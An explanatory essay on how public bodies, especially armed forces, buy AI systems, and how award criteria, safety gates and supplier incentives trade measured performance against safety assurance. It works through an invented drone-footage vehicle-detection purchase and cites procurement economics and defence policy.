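# Measured performance and safety assurance in buying AI systems

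## What buyers measure and what assurance means

Procurement is how a public body acquires goods and services. When it buys an artificial intelligence (AI) system, it usually has to choose between products whose behaviour comes from training on data, and which nobody can fully check by reading the code. Buyers therefore rely on running the competing systems on test material and comparing the scores. They also need grounds for believing that the system they pick will not cause unacceptable harm in use, and these are harder to obtain. Armed forces and civilian agencies both have to consider how far pursuing good scores takes the place of looking for evidence of safety, and when it helps them find that evidence.

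In a hypothetical purchase, an army wants software that picks out military vehicles in drone footage and marks them on a screen for a human analyst. Of the two final bids, Bid A's software finds 94 of every 100 military vehicles in the army's demonstration footage, and Bid B's finds 89. The army most fears that the software will label a civilian vehicle as military and that an attack on the people inside will follow. Neither system makes this error during the demonstration. Bid A's supplier offers a single figure from its own tests to show that the error is rare. Bid B's supplier provides results from several regions and seasons, a list of the situations in which its software went wrong, and a check by an outside laboratory.

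The army has better reason to believe that Bid B rarely mislabels civilian vehicles. This doesn't prove that Bid B is safer, because Bid A may mislabel them as rarely or even less often. The army must decide how many missed military vehicles it will accept in exchange for the stronger assurance.

### Where measurement enters a purchase

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides a typical military procurement into six phases, starting with an assessment of operational requirements. The buyer has no product to measure yet, but it can measure its present practice, for instance how many vehicles its analysts miss unaided and how many civilian ones they misjudge. Without that baseline, the buyer cannot check a later claim of improvement. Goussac and Boulanin also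 want buyers to ask, before going further, whether a method without AI would achieve the same thing.

The buyer then specifies technical requirements, which Goussac and Boulanin want to be "explicit, testable and contractable". The requirement "finds at least 85 of 100 military vehicles in daylight" is already testable, but somebody must first turn "does not endanger civilians" into a number, such as the largest share of civilian vehicles that the software may label as military. That number is a proxy measure, a measurable substitute for a property that is hard to measure.

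In the third phase, the buyer explores what suppliers can offer and invites tenders. Some buyers already measure performance at this stage. The UK Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, a tender notice of 3 September 2026, invites suppliers to compete on military object detection and promises to assess them on how their models perform, "rather than on written proposals alone". That software is for autonomous drones in a swarm, whereas the invented purchase is for an analyst at a screen. Evaluation, negotiation and selection follow, and the buyer adds up points to rank the bids.

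Buyers get proof mainly in the fifth phase, contract and delivery management. According to Goussac and Boulanin, the contract sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove, including its claims about test results, and who is responsible for which failures. The buyer tests what the supplier delivers. In the last phase, review, the buyer can compare the system's performance in use with what the supplier promised.

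For AI systems, these phases often overlap and repeat because suppliers keep retraining their models. A score from the selection phase may apply to an older version than the one delivered.

Across these phases, a buyer can use five instruments to deal with a property it cares about. The purchase and the figures in the table are invented.

| Instrument | What it is | In the drone-footage purchase |
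|---|---|---|
| Technical requirement | A description of what the system must or must not do, and under which conditions | In daylight footage, at most 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 receives the label "military" |
| Gate | A pass-or-fail minimum that a bid must meet before scoring | The bid includes test results on civilian vehicles from at least two regions |
| Award criterion | A published factor on which the buyer scores competing bids; its weight is its share of the total score | Share of military vehicles found, 60 points of 100 |
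| Acceptance test | A trial that the delivered system must pass before the buyer takes it over | A run on army footage that the supplier has never seen |
| Contract term | A duty that binds a party after signature | The supplier reports every mislabelling it learns of and retests after each update |

Safety depends a lot on whether the buyer uses a gate or an award criterion. Points are interchangeable, so under award criteria Bid A can make up for thin evidence on civilian vehicles by finding more tanks, which it cannot do at a gate. But a gate gives no credit for anything above the minimum, so once both bids have passed, Bid B gets no credit for its extra evidence. What the gate checks also matters. The British competition requires suppliers to have registered on two platforms before they enter, but this gate checks their paperwork, not the behaviour of their models. An acceptance test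 can stop a bad delivery, but it comes too late to change the choice of supplier. A technical requirement has little force unless the buyer carries it over into at least one of the other four instruments.

### Four properties that come apart

Performance is how well a system does its intended task on a stated measure, such as the share of military vehicles it finds. Reliability is how consistently it performs across repeated runs, under changed conditions and over time. NIST, the US standards institute, uses a similar definition from an international standard, which says a reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to users, the buyer's own side or third parties. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has a required property in its intended use.

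Bid A could reach its 94 in clear summer footage and drop to 60 in snow, which would be performance without reliability. Another system might find 60 vehicles in every 100 whatever the weather, and an analyst who knows this can plan around it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between performance and reliability in AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks with software tools. They tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 on two sets of tasks and ran every task five times. Accuracy rose markedly over those two years, while overall reliability improved only a little. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An image detector is a different kind of program, so its gap may be a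 different size, but a buyer still cannot measure reliability from a single run with a single score.

Engineers have long warned that a system can be reliable without being safe. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, wrote in *Communications of the ACM* that reliability and safety are different properties that sometimes conflict. Her example is a chemical plant that produces its chemicals very dependably while polluting the land around it. In the drone purchase, the equivalent would be a detector that is perfectly consistent across repeated runs because it labels every civilian water tanker as a military fuel truck in all weathers.

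Leveson also insists that safety is a property of a whole system, including its people, and that nobody can establish it for software alone. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe in that launcher, but when engineers reused it in Ariane 5, it led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite. Similarly, a wrong label on a screen causes harm only if the analyst accepts it and somebody acts on it. To judge safety, the army therefore has to consider the analyst's workload, the time allowed for a second look and what happens to a label further up the chain. It also has to consider the operating conditions, meaning the stated settings, users and inputs for which the evidence is valid.

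It is easy to make a system safe if it doesn't have to perform well. A detector that never labels anything will never label a civilian vehicle as military, but it is useless. It is also unsafe if anyone assumes that a road where the detector has labeled nothing is empty, because a missed military vehicle can endanger the army's own soldiers.

Assurance differs in kind from the other three because it concerns what people are entitled to believe about a system. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), adopts a definition by David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses. Under this definition, a system is assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. For Tate, trustworthiness requires that the system dependably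 does its job well, that it dependably refrains from doing undesirable things, and that the people who work with it dependably use it correctly. The army might have excellent evidence on how well Bid B finds vehicles but none on how analysts behave after six hours of watching its labels.

So a buyer can have assurance of performance without assurance of safety, and a safe system can lack assurance altogether. Bid A may be in that position. Justified confidence can also turn out wrong, for example when sound tests happen to miss the one road on which the software fails. The plural can mislead, because a supplier's "assurances" are promises. Goussac and Boulanin point out that demanding them is not the same as verifying them, and they want states to keep their own experts, or trusted outside evaluators, who can test suppliers' claims. This work is part of test and evaluation, in which a buyer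 runs trials and judges the results to check a system against its requirements. A supplier can also set out its evidence in a structured argument called an assurance case.

### Two meanings of capability

Model capability is what an AI model can do, and people usually judge it by test scores. Rabanser and colleagues use the word in this sense when they write that gains in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability. Military capability is the ability to achieve an operational effect, which takes people, training, equipment and support as well as a model.

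As the National Academies describe US Air Force practice, developmental tests check whether a system meets its technical specification and the contract, while operational tests check whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with it under realistic conditions. After the first fielding, the service declares "initial operating capability" once an ordinary unit, not a test unit, can use the system effectively. It declares "full" operating capability, often several years later, once the system has been shown to perform all its intended missions and the unit can both use and maintain it. Bid A's 94 in 100 is a measure of model capability. For the army to gain a military capability, footage must also reach the software in time, analysts must know when to doubt a label, and someone must keep the whole arrangement running.

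Official documents do not clearly separate model capability from military capability. In the British tender notice, "capability" covers both the computer vision that suppliers develop and what Defence will deploy in a drone swarm. The ambiguity matters when someone claims that safety requirements reduce capability. If the army has Bid A's software adjusted so that it needs stronger evidence before it labels a vehicle as military, the software will find fewer military vehicles, and model capability will fall on that measure. Military capability may still rise if analysts have been spending hours rechecking false labels, but it may fall if they look only at what the software marks.

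### Why performance is easier to score than safety

A short demonstration can show performance. An hour of footage from a busy road may contain several hundred vehicles, and if many are military, each one the software finds or misses counts toward its score. But if the software mislabels only one civilian vehicle in several thousand as military, most demonstrations of that length will contain no such error. Both bids can then appear free of these errors even if their true error rates differ. Telling them apart would take far more footage than a demonstration offers.

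More footage of the same kind would solve only part of the problem, because the dangerous errors may come from conditions the buyer has not yet encountered. The National Academies consider it certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. They give the example of a model that mislabels an object it has never seen, and note how serious this becomes when the label is used in a targeting decision. Simulation is also limited, because it covers only the situations its designers thought of. Leveson observes that autonomous cars still had accidents on real roads after developers had put them through billions of simulated cases.

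Failures also differ greatly in severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes a common pattern in AI agents in which most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. An average hides the catastrophic ones, so a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look excellent. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit.

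The requirement itself may also be wrong. In the hundreds of accidents involving software that Leveson has examined, the flaw almost always lay in the requirements, and a test can only check a system against the requirements it has. If the army's list of civilian vehicles leaves out farm machinery, both bids can pass every test and still mark a combine harvester as a military vehicle. Leveson concludes that testing cannot measure whether a system is acceptably safe. The National Academies take a less strict position, treating tests as the source of the evidence that completes an assurance argument. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody mistakes the test result for the whole argument. With machine learning, a trained detector can also fail when the requirement is sound, and Goussac and Boulanin note that engineers who cannot explain how a system reached its output struggle to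 find where a failure came from.

Safety can still be measured. Rabanser and colleagues counted how often agents in a simulated customer-service job broke rules, such as the rule to verify a customer's identity, and graded how bad each breach was. The most capable models from each provider broke the fewest, so good performance and safe behaviour can improve together. But the researchers had to write down the rules first, and they relied on another language model to judge the breaches.

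Defence bodies have made less progress on measuring safety than on measuring related properties. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) lists definitions and metrics for dozens of properties. It suggests metrics for reliability, robustness and dependability, but lists the metric as "None" for all five entries under "Safety Properties". Those entries include sovereignty and certification, and none directly concerns harm to bystanders, so the missing metrics partly reflect how the working group sorted its list.

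Britain's object detection competition runs on a shared testing platform, the AI Model Arena. According to the Defence AI Centre's November 2025 announcement, *Launching the AI Model Arena*, the platform assesses models on performance, reliability, robustness and security. Safety is not a separate criterion, although robustness and security are relevant to it, and the centre leaves more comprehensive testing to the stages before deployment. The Arena is meant to narrow a field of up to 100 suppliers, so they have a strong incentive to improve what it scores. A model whose main strength is that it seldom mislabels civilian vehicles benefits only to the extent that this raises its score on one of the four criteria, and it may be eliminated before the fuller tests begin.

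## Setting award criteria and foreseeing what suppliers will improve

A supplier preparing a bid has limited engineers and time. If the army gives 60 points of 100 for the share of military vehicles the software finds, the supplier will probably put most of its engineers on finding more of them, and few will look into why the software mistakes a water tanker for a fuel truck. The army can foresee much of this before it publishes its award criteria if it knows whether the two kinds of work compete for the same people and how accurately it can measure the results of each. It can then use the weights to work out how much safety a supplier may give up for one more point of performance.

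### One supplier with two tasks

In economics, a principal pays an agent to do work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies agents who divide their effort among several tasks. The principal cannot observe effort, so it pays according to measured results, which contain random error. Agents who dislike risk want extra pay for bearing that error. Noisier measurement therefore makes a task more expensive to reward, and the best reward for it is weaker.

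When a supplier has several tasks, the best reward for each also depends on the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when two tasks compete for an agent's time, difficulty in measuring one is a reason to weaken the reward for the other, even if the principal can measure the other perfectly. In the drone purchase, the rate of mislabelled civilian vehicles is the noisy measure. If the army therefore gives it little weight but gives heavy weight to vehicles found, engineers will shift their time away from safety. The army might do better to reward both weakly.

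One of their examples is home remodelling. A homeowner can easily measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not whether the contractor pays attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This holds only if the contractor will do some careful work without being rewarded for it. An AI supplier may have its own reasons to work on safety, such as fear of liability or the wish to keep other customers, but the army should check that these reasons exist before relying on them.

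A smaller model, which leaves out measurement error, makes the mechanism visible. A supplier chooses how much effort p to put into performance and how much effort s into safety. Its cost is

(p² + s²)/2 + g·p·s

and its reward is a·p + b·s. Here a and b stand for what the supplier expects to gain from one more unit of each kind of effort, mainly through a better chance of winning. The number g, between −1 and 1, describes how the two kinds of work affect each other. If g is positive, work on one makes the other more expensive, for instance because both need the same engineers. If g is negative, work on one makes the other cheaper, as when more carefully labelled training footage helps with both.

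The supplier increases each effort until one more unit costs as much as it earns. This gives two equations, p + g·s = a and s + g·p = b, and solving them gives

s = (b − g·a)/(1 − g²) and p = (a − g·b)/(1 − g²).

If the formula for s gives a negative number, the supplier does no safety work and p equals a.

| Interaction g | Reward for performance a | Reward for safety b | Performance effort p | Safety effort s |
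|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

When the tasks compete, the supplier works on safety only if b/a is greater than g. With a = 1 and g = 0.5, safety effort stops once b falls to 0.5, even though the buyer is still paying for safety. Raising the reward for performance can also end safety effort, even if the reward for safety stays the same. With g still at 0.5 and b at 0.6, raising a from 1 to 1.2 is enough.

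In the fourth row, the buyer leaves b at 0.5 and halves a. Safety effort returns, but performance effort falls by two thirds, so the buyer gains only if it values safety highly enough. With g = −0.5, the supplier works on safety even when b = 0, because that work makes performance easier to achieve. For AI systems, the sign of g may differ between safety properties.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive how strongly a principal should reward the measurable task when it cannot measure the other at all. In the notation of the small model, the best reward for performance is

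a = (Bp − g·Bs) / (1 + r·σ²·(1 − g²)).

Bp and Bs are the values to the buyer of one more unit of performance and of safety effort, r is the supplier's dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the error in measuring performance. If Bp and Bs are both 1 and performance can be measured without error, the performance weight a should be 0.5 when the tasks compete (g = 0.5) and 1.5 when they support each other (g = −0.5). If g is 0.5 and safety is worth more than twice as much as performance, a becomes negative. No army will penalise a supplier for better tank detection, and the formula holds only if the supplier does some safety work without being rewarded for it. But it shows that a buyer who cannot measure safety should adjust the performance weight according to how the two kinds of work interact.

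Holmstrom and Milgrom write that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives", meaning that a principal can restrict the activities that compete with the neglected task instead of weakening a reward. The army could forbid suppliers to adjust their models after seeing the demonstration footage, which would leave them less to gain from a last month of tuning.

A principal can also divide the work between two agents. In their theory, it does best to give one agent the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and the other agent the remaining tasks, with weak incentives. The army might reward the supplier for vehicles found and pay an outside laboratory a fixed fee to look for mislabelled civilian vehicles. The laboratory can find the errors, but only the supplier can retrain the model, so the army cannot separate the two tasks completely.

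A related failure is described by Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was concerned with monetary policy in the 1970s. In its popular form, the law holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target. This differs from the multitask model, in which the performance score can remain accurate while the supplier neglects something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her geography classes answers to the statewide test to improve her own rating, so her pupils' results no longer showed what they had learned.

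A safety criterion may stop suppliers from neglecting safety and still be subject to Goodhart's law. If the army announces that it will count mislabelled cars, vans and buses, suppliers will train their systems on those vehicles. The measured error rate will fall, but mistakes with other civilian vehicles may remain as common as before.

### A utility that scored its contractors' safety record

*Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) studies a buyer that included suppliers' measured safety records in its award rule. The buyer, Acea, supplies electricity and water to about 1.6 million customers around Rome. It introduced a new system of inspections in October 2007, after fatal accidents among the contractors who maintain its power grid. Its engineers visited randomly chosen sites and checked up to 136 parameters, including protective equipment,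 warning signs, materials and the workers' legal status. In a typical audit, they could check about 33 parameters, about 85% of which concerned safety.

Each parameter was either compliant or not, and each had a weight from 2 to 10. The weighted share of compliant results over the previous 12 months became the supplier's "reputation index". At first Acea told its suppliers only that it was modernising its paperwork. In December 2007 it announced that it would use the index to award future contracts, under the rule

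score = 0.75 × discount + 0.25 × index,

where the discount is the fraction by which a bid undercuts the maximum price that Acea has set.

The index counts for a quarter of the score, and under this rule 10 points on it are worth 3.3 percentage points of discount. A supplier that stayed at 25% compliance would have to offer almost 22 percentage points more discount than a rival that reached 90%. Before the announcement, the average winning discount was about 22%.

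Compliance rose from 25% to more than 80% before Acea held its first auction under the new rule, and later settled at about 90%. Compliance on worksite safety averaged 31% before the announcement, 75% between the announcement and the first scored auctions, and 92% during them. Suppliers improved whether they won often or rarely. They also paid attention to the weights, and the heavily weighted parameters went from being the most likely to fail an inspection before the announcement to the most likely to pass afterwards. Suppliers also quickly corrected problems they could fix cheaply within a month, such as missing helmets.

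Under the multitask model, work outside the index might have suffered, but Andreyanov and colleagues found no sign of this. Delays and cost overruns, which the index left out, did not get worse. Long blackouts fell by about 43 minutes per customer per year relative to other utilities. Acea's engineers attributed the lack of neglect to the 136 parameters, which they said covered everything that mattered in the work.

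Acea had left its water business out of the reform, and leakage there neither improved nor worsened relative to comparable companies. This makes it less likely that electricity service got better because of a general improvement at Acea. It is weaker evidence about whether contractors neglected unscored work, because that would show up in the unscored parts of their work on the grid. No other utility had comparable audit data, so the case that the announcement caused the rise in compliance depends on timing. The timing fits well, since compliance jumped after four of Acea's five meetings with suppliers.

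The improvement cost Acea very little. Between the announcement and the first scored auctions, its winning discounts did not change significantly compared with those of other public buyers. They rose by about 6 percentage points at first, when suppliers competed for contracts to build a record, and fell back by a similar amount once most had a good one. Andreyanov and colleagues value the shorter blackouts at €6.6 million a year and the reduction in fatal accidents at €3.5 to €5.3 million a year.

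The accident figure is doubtful. It is based on a rule of thumb, used by safety engineers since the 1930s, that one death occurs for every 200,000 to 300,000 small departures from safe behaviour. By that rule, the reform prevented 0.54 to 0.82 deaths a year, but a search of local newspapers had found only four deaths on Acea's contracts in 15 years, or about 0.27 a year. The case for the reform holds without this estimate, because even in the worst case considered, higher prices would have cost Acea €2.2 million a year, well below the value of the shorter blackouts.

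It is less clear why the work improved at almost no extra price. Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini (2016) argued in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, an earlier version of the study, that suppliers had mainly been shirking because nothing depended on their conduct. The 2023 version adds a bidding model, which suggests that the scored auctions forced low-cost suppliers and suppliers with good records to bid more aggressively against each other. In the model, the winner's expected profit fell by roughly 12%.

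Suppliers strongly opposed the new rule. It also led to a legal dispute, because European law let buyers score the bid, whereas the index described the bidder. New management ended the scored auctions in June 2011, after about 35 had been held. Acea kept the inspections and gave its inspectors the power to halt work after a major violation, and compliance stayed at around 90%. The award weight started the improvement, but something else must have helped sustain it.

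The law has changed since then. Bocconi University notes that a 2014 European directive allows buyers to use past performance to limit who may bid. According to Acea's *Sustainability of the supply chain*, the company now monitors its suppliers with a rating that includes social and environmental indicators.

Scoring suppliers on past performance can also shut out newcomers, who have no record to score. Acea gave every supplier with fewer than seven audits in the past year the average index of the other bidders. *Past performance and entry in procurement* (Butler, Carbone and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment which found that some rules based on past performance discourage entry, but well-designed ones can increase both entry and quality without raising the buyer's costs.

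An army buying vehicle-recognition software would lack several of Acea's advantages. An inspector can see whether a worker wears a helmet, but nobody has a complete list of the vehicles that might confuse a detector. Acea's contractors already knew how to comply, and its managers attributed most of the gains to better management at those firms. An AI supplier may not know how to remove a rare error even if it wants to. Andreyanov and colleagues consider the system suitable only where a buyer awards many similar contracts. An army may buy a detector once in several years, and by then a supplier's record will describe a model it no longer sells. The study is still good evidence that suppliers examine the weights and act on them even before a rule takes effect.

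### Three bids under three rules

Suppose a third supplier enters the drone purchase, and the army's evaluators score each bid from 0 to 100 for performance, safety and price, with cheaper bids scoring higher on price. A performance score of 95 is a mark on this scale and does not mean 95 vehicles in 100. The safety score could come from test results or an assurance case.

| Bid | Performance | Safety | Price |
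|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 40 | 80 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 70 |
| C | 90 | 61 | 85 |

Each of the three bids can win, depending on the rule. The weights stand in the order performance, safety, price.

| Rule | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 70/10/20 | 86.5 | 82.0 | 86.1 | A |
| Weights of 50/30/20 | 75.5 | 82.0 | 80.3 | B |
| Safety gate of 60, then 75/25 on performance and price | Excluded | 81.25 | 88.75 | C |

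Each rule sets an exchange rate between performance and safety, whether or not the army has thought about it. If a bid's price score stays the same, the number of lost safety points that one extra point of performance makes up for is the performance weight divided by the safety weight. This is seven points under 70/10/20 and only 1.67 under 50/30/20.

A bid with a safety score below 60 fails the gate however well it performs, and safety points above 60 add nothing to its total. Bid B therefore gets no credit for scoring 24 safety points more than Bid C. Without the gate, Bid A would have won with a combined score of 91.25 for performance and price.

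The army can also calculate the weights at which the winner changes. If it keeps price at 20 and moves weight from performance to safety, A wins when the safety weight is below about 11.5, C wins between 11.5 and about 24, and B wins above that. A safety weight of 10 is therefore close to the point where C overtakes A. At that weight, A's lead of 0.4 over C corresponds to less than 0.6 points of performance, and a slightly different hour of footage could reverse it.

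These exchange rates correspond to b/a in the small model if a unit of effort raises either score by the same amount. With g = 0.5, a supplier facing weights of 70 and 10 would do no safety work. With weights of 50 and 30, it would do only about one unit of safety work for every seven units of performance work. The weights that select Bid B today might therefore do little to make future bids safer.

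Gaining a point on one scale may take much less work than gaining a point on another. Suppose one more month of work can raise a bid's performance by 2 points or its safety by 10. Under 70/10/20, the performance work adds 1.4 points to the bid's total and the safety work adds 1, so the supplier works on performance. Under 50/30/20, they add 1 and 3, so it works on safety. Under the gate, Bid C gains 1.5 points from performance and nothing from safety. Bid A would need two months of safety work to pass, so with only one month left its supplier has no reason to start. Before publishing a rule, the army can do this calculation with its own engineers' estimates and ask whether it wants the work the rule would reward.

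Published weights can also mislead if the evaluators use only part of a scale. They might find the safety evidence hard to judge and give all three bids similar marks, such as 70 for A, 75 for B and 72 for C. With weights of 50/30/20, the totals are 84.5, 79 and 83.6, and Bid A wins even though safety officially counts for 30%. To prevent this, the army has to describe in advance what evidence earns 40 points and what earns 85.

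### How suppliers exploit each rule

Some buyers set a minimum for every requirement except price and accept the cheapest bid that meets them all. US federal agencies call this "lowest price technically acceptable". With minimum scores of 85 for performance and 60 for safety, B and C pass and C wins on price. C's supplier then has a reason to let performance slip from 90 to 85 before the next competition if that saves money. This rule suits goods when the buyer has no use for anything above the minimums and can check each one cheaply. Software that could contribute to an attack on civilians fails at least the second condition.

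In a scoring auction, suppliers bid on quality as well as price, and a published formula turns each offer into a total, for example by weighting the criteria 70/10/20. In standard auction theory, a buyer that values quality does better with a scoring auction than by setting a minimum standard and taking the lowest price, because it can get extra quality from whichever supplier produces it cheaply.

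Che's *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* shows that a buyer who can commit to a formula for scoring bids does best by giving quality less credit than the buyer attaches to it. Efficient suppliers profit from the buyer's ignorance of their costs, and generous rewards for quality increase that profit. If the buyer rewards quality a little less, it gets somewhat lower quality but saves more on the price than the lost quality was worth to it.

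This argument is hard to apply to safety because it concerns the buyer's own benefit, and people in civilian vehicles are not party to the purchase. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) counts procurement among the market mechanisms that could steer AI suppliers towards safety. But it describes AI risk as a market failure in which firms do not price the harm to others, and it does not claim that markets alone can protect society. An army that followed Che's advice without first counting harm to bystanders as one of its own costs would save money while bystanders bore the harm.

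Asker and Cantillon (2010) compared scoring auctions with bargaining and found that the auctions serve the buyer better and often come close to the best possible result. Their model assumes that quality is "contractible", meaning that the parties can specify it in a contract and enforce it, as in their example of highway repair. The share of military vehicles found in unseen footage comes fairly close to this condition, but the army cannot easily check a promise to mislabel no more than one civilian vehicle in 10,000, because the error is so rare. If the formula gives points for that promise, the most optimistic supplier gets them. Acea's suppliers could not earn points with promises, because Acea scored what its inspectors had already seen.

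| What the buyer scores or requires | How suppliers can exploit it | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted test scores | Work on the cheapest points, cover weak safety with strong performance, and tune the model to the known test | Calculate the exchange rates in advance and test on footage that no supplier has seen |
| A safety gate | Stop just above the minimum and lobby for a low one | Derive the minimum from the harm it can tolerate, and give some weight to evidence above it |
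| Lowest acceptable price | Cut everything down to the minimum | Keep this rule for simple goods with minimums that are cheap to check |
| Promised quality in a scoring auction | Promise more than the product can deliver | Give points only for what it can verify, and make payment depend on an acceptance test |
| Past record | Correct the heavily weighted items first, befriend the inspectors, and use the record to keep newcomers out | Choose sites and inspectors at random, and give newcomers an average score |

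A buyer can combine a minimum safety score with weights. If the army excludes every bid below 60 on safety and then applies 50/30/20 to the rest, A drops out, and B beats C by 82 to 80.3. Suppliers can't make up for falling below the minimum with better performance, and those that pass it still gain from better safety evidence. How well this works depends on how accurate the safety score is. If the score can be wrong by five points in either direction, Bid C, which scored 61, may deserve only 56, and an excluded bid that scored 58 may deserve 63. Raising the minimum excludes more bids like C, but it also excludes more suppliers whose systems are safe enough, leaving the army with fewer bids to choose from.

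## Writing the requirement: safety as part of capability or as a limit on it

The army's evaluators can score or exclude a bid on safety grounds only if the requirement covers safety. The requirement's author can list a low rate of mislabelled civilian vehicles alongside the share of military vehicles found, as one more thing that makes the software useful, or set it as a limit that the software must respect however useful it is. Treating safety as part of capability is attractive in defence because it gives commanders a selfish reason to want safety, but this argument works badly for harm to anyone outside the army.

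### What an unsafe system costs its owner

The UK Ministry of Defence has made this view official policy in its *Defence Acquisition Safety Policy* (JSP 376, 2024), which applies to every British defence acquisition programme. The policy treats safety as "an enabler for military capability" and lists safety requirements under "Performance" in the document that sets out what users need. It describes a programme by its performance, cost and time, and counts safety as part of performance. A manager who cuts the budget or brings forward the delivery date therefore has to consider the effect on safety.

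Engineers can often remove a hazard cheaply while the design is still open. Later they have fewer options, and each one reduces performance, raises costs and delays the schedule more. For this reason, the MOD expects early safety work to improve both capability and readiness, though this is not a measured result.

In the drone purchase, an analyst who has seen the software label a few delivery vans as military may start rechecking every label, which takes up the time the software was meant to save. A commander may withdraw the software after an attack on civilians, and by then the unit may have fewer people who can work without it. Under JSP 376, a unit may also have to stop using equipment that loses a required certificate.

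A system can also harm its own side directly. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew, and later a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between the two incidents, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the battery had mistaken the Tornado for a radar-homing missile. The causes it listed included the Patriot's criteria for classifying missiles, its crew's training and a probable fault in the Tornado's identification equipment.

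The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that the Patriot had defended well against Iraqi ballistic missiles. It also noted that the system worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That way of operating suits a heavy missile attack, but in this war there were thousands of coalition flights for every missile. A buyer who scored the Patriot only on interceptions would have rated it highly. The friendly-fire incidents show that a system can do its main task well and still kill the people it is supposed to protect, but they don't show how much military capability the coalition lost as a result.

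Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, apply the argument to national policy. They say that accepting more risk to adopt AI quickly may itself put the United States at a disadvantage. Their opponents hold that the country must adopt AI quickly to stay ahead of China and should accept more risk to do so.

Khlaaf and Myers West begin with risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which somebody has to act. The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths per million people a year, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought engineers should estimate risks and democratic institutions should decide which ones to accept. No public body has set such thresholds for AI, so developers set their own. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, armed forces then accept systems that would have failed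 established military tests, and some of these systems give an enemy new ways to attack. When a military system shares a model with commercial products, an attacker may be able to corrupt the model's training data or steal its parameters.

This last step has the best support, because security researchers have carried out such attacks on commercial models. The historical step is weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West credit strict nuclear thresholds with helping the United States keep its technological lead, but there is no Cold War with looser thresholds to compare against. They also don't measure how much effectiveness any force has lost through weak thresholds. They focus mainly on foundation models, which developers train for general tasks. A detector trained only on the army's own footage would give attackers fewer openings than one built on a commercial model.

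Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the acceptable level of risk, arguing that AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people. Suppose the army's analysts mislabel 3 civilian vehicles in 1,000 and the software mislabels 2. The analysts' errors may be scattered, while the software may make all of its errors in one village where people drive an unusual kind of truck. The army can't tell from the lower average alone whether that risk is acceptable, but it still needs the analysts' error rate to judge what it loses by waiting for better software.

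### An effectiveness formula from 1965

In 1965, the Weapon System Effectiveness Industry Advisory Committee, which worked for the US Air Force, published a way to combine these considerations in one number. In its simplest form,

effectiveness = availability × dependability × capability.

Availability is the probability that the system is ready when a mission begins. Dependability is the probability that a system that was ready at the start keeps working until the end. Capability is how well the system achieves the mission's aim while it works, so in this formula it means something close to performance. In the drone purchase, capability could be the share of military vehicles that the working software finds. The figures below are invented.

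| Version of the detector | Availability | Dependability | Capability | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds more vehicles | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Fails less often | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

The version that fails less often ranks higher, even though it finds 10 fewer vehicles in every 100 while it is working. The other version would need a dependability of about 0.87 to rank equally.

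When weighted points are added under weights of 70/10/20, one point of performance always makes up for seven points of safety. If the factors are multiplied instead, the exchange rate depends on the system's current scores. For the version that finds more vehicles, one point of dependability is worth about 1.2 points of capability. If its dependability were only 0.40, one point of dependability would be worth about 2.4 points of capability. A supplier therefore gains most by improving the weakest factor, unless that factor is much harder to improve.

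The simple product treats a failed system as worth nothing. The committee's full method is more flexible. It lists the states in which a system can start a mission, the chances of moving from one state to another, and how well the system does in each. With just two states, working and failed, this becomes

E = A·[D·C + (1 − D)·F] + (1 − A)·F,

where F is the share of military vehicles that the team still finds when the software is out of action. With F = 0, the formula gives the figures in the table. But suppose the analysts notice every failure and find half of the vehicles by themselves. With F = 0.5, the version that finds more vehicles scores 0.82 and the one that fails less often scores 0.81, so the order reverses. The two are level when F is about 0.38.

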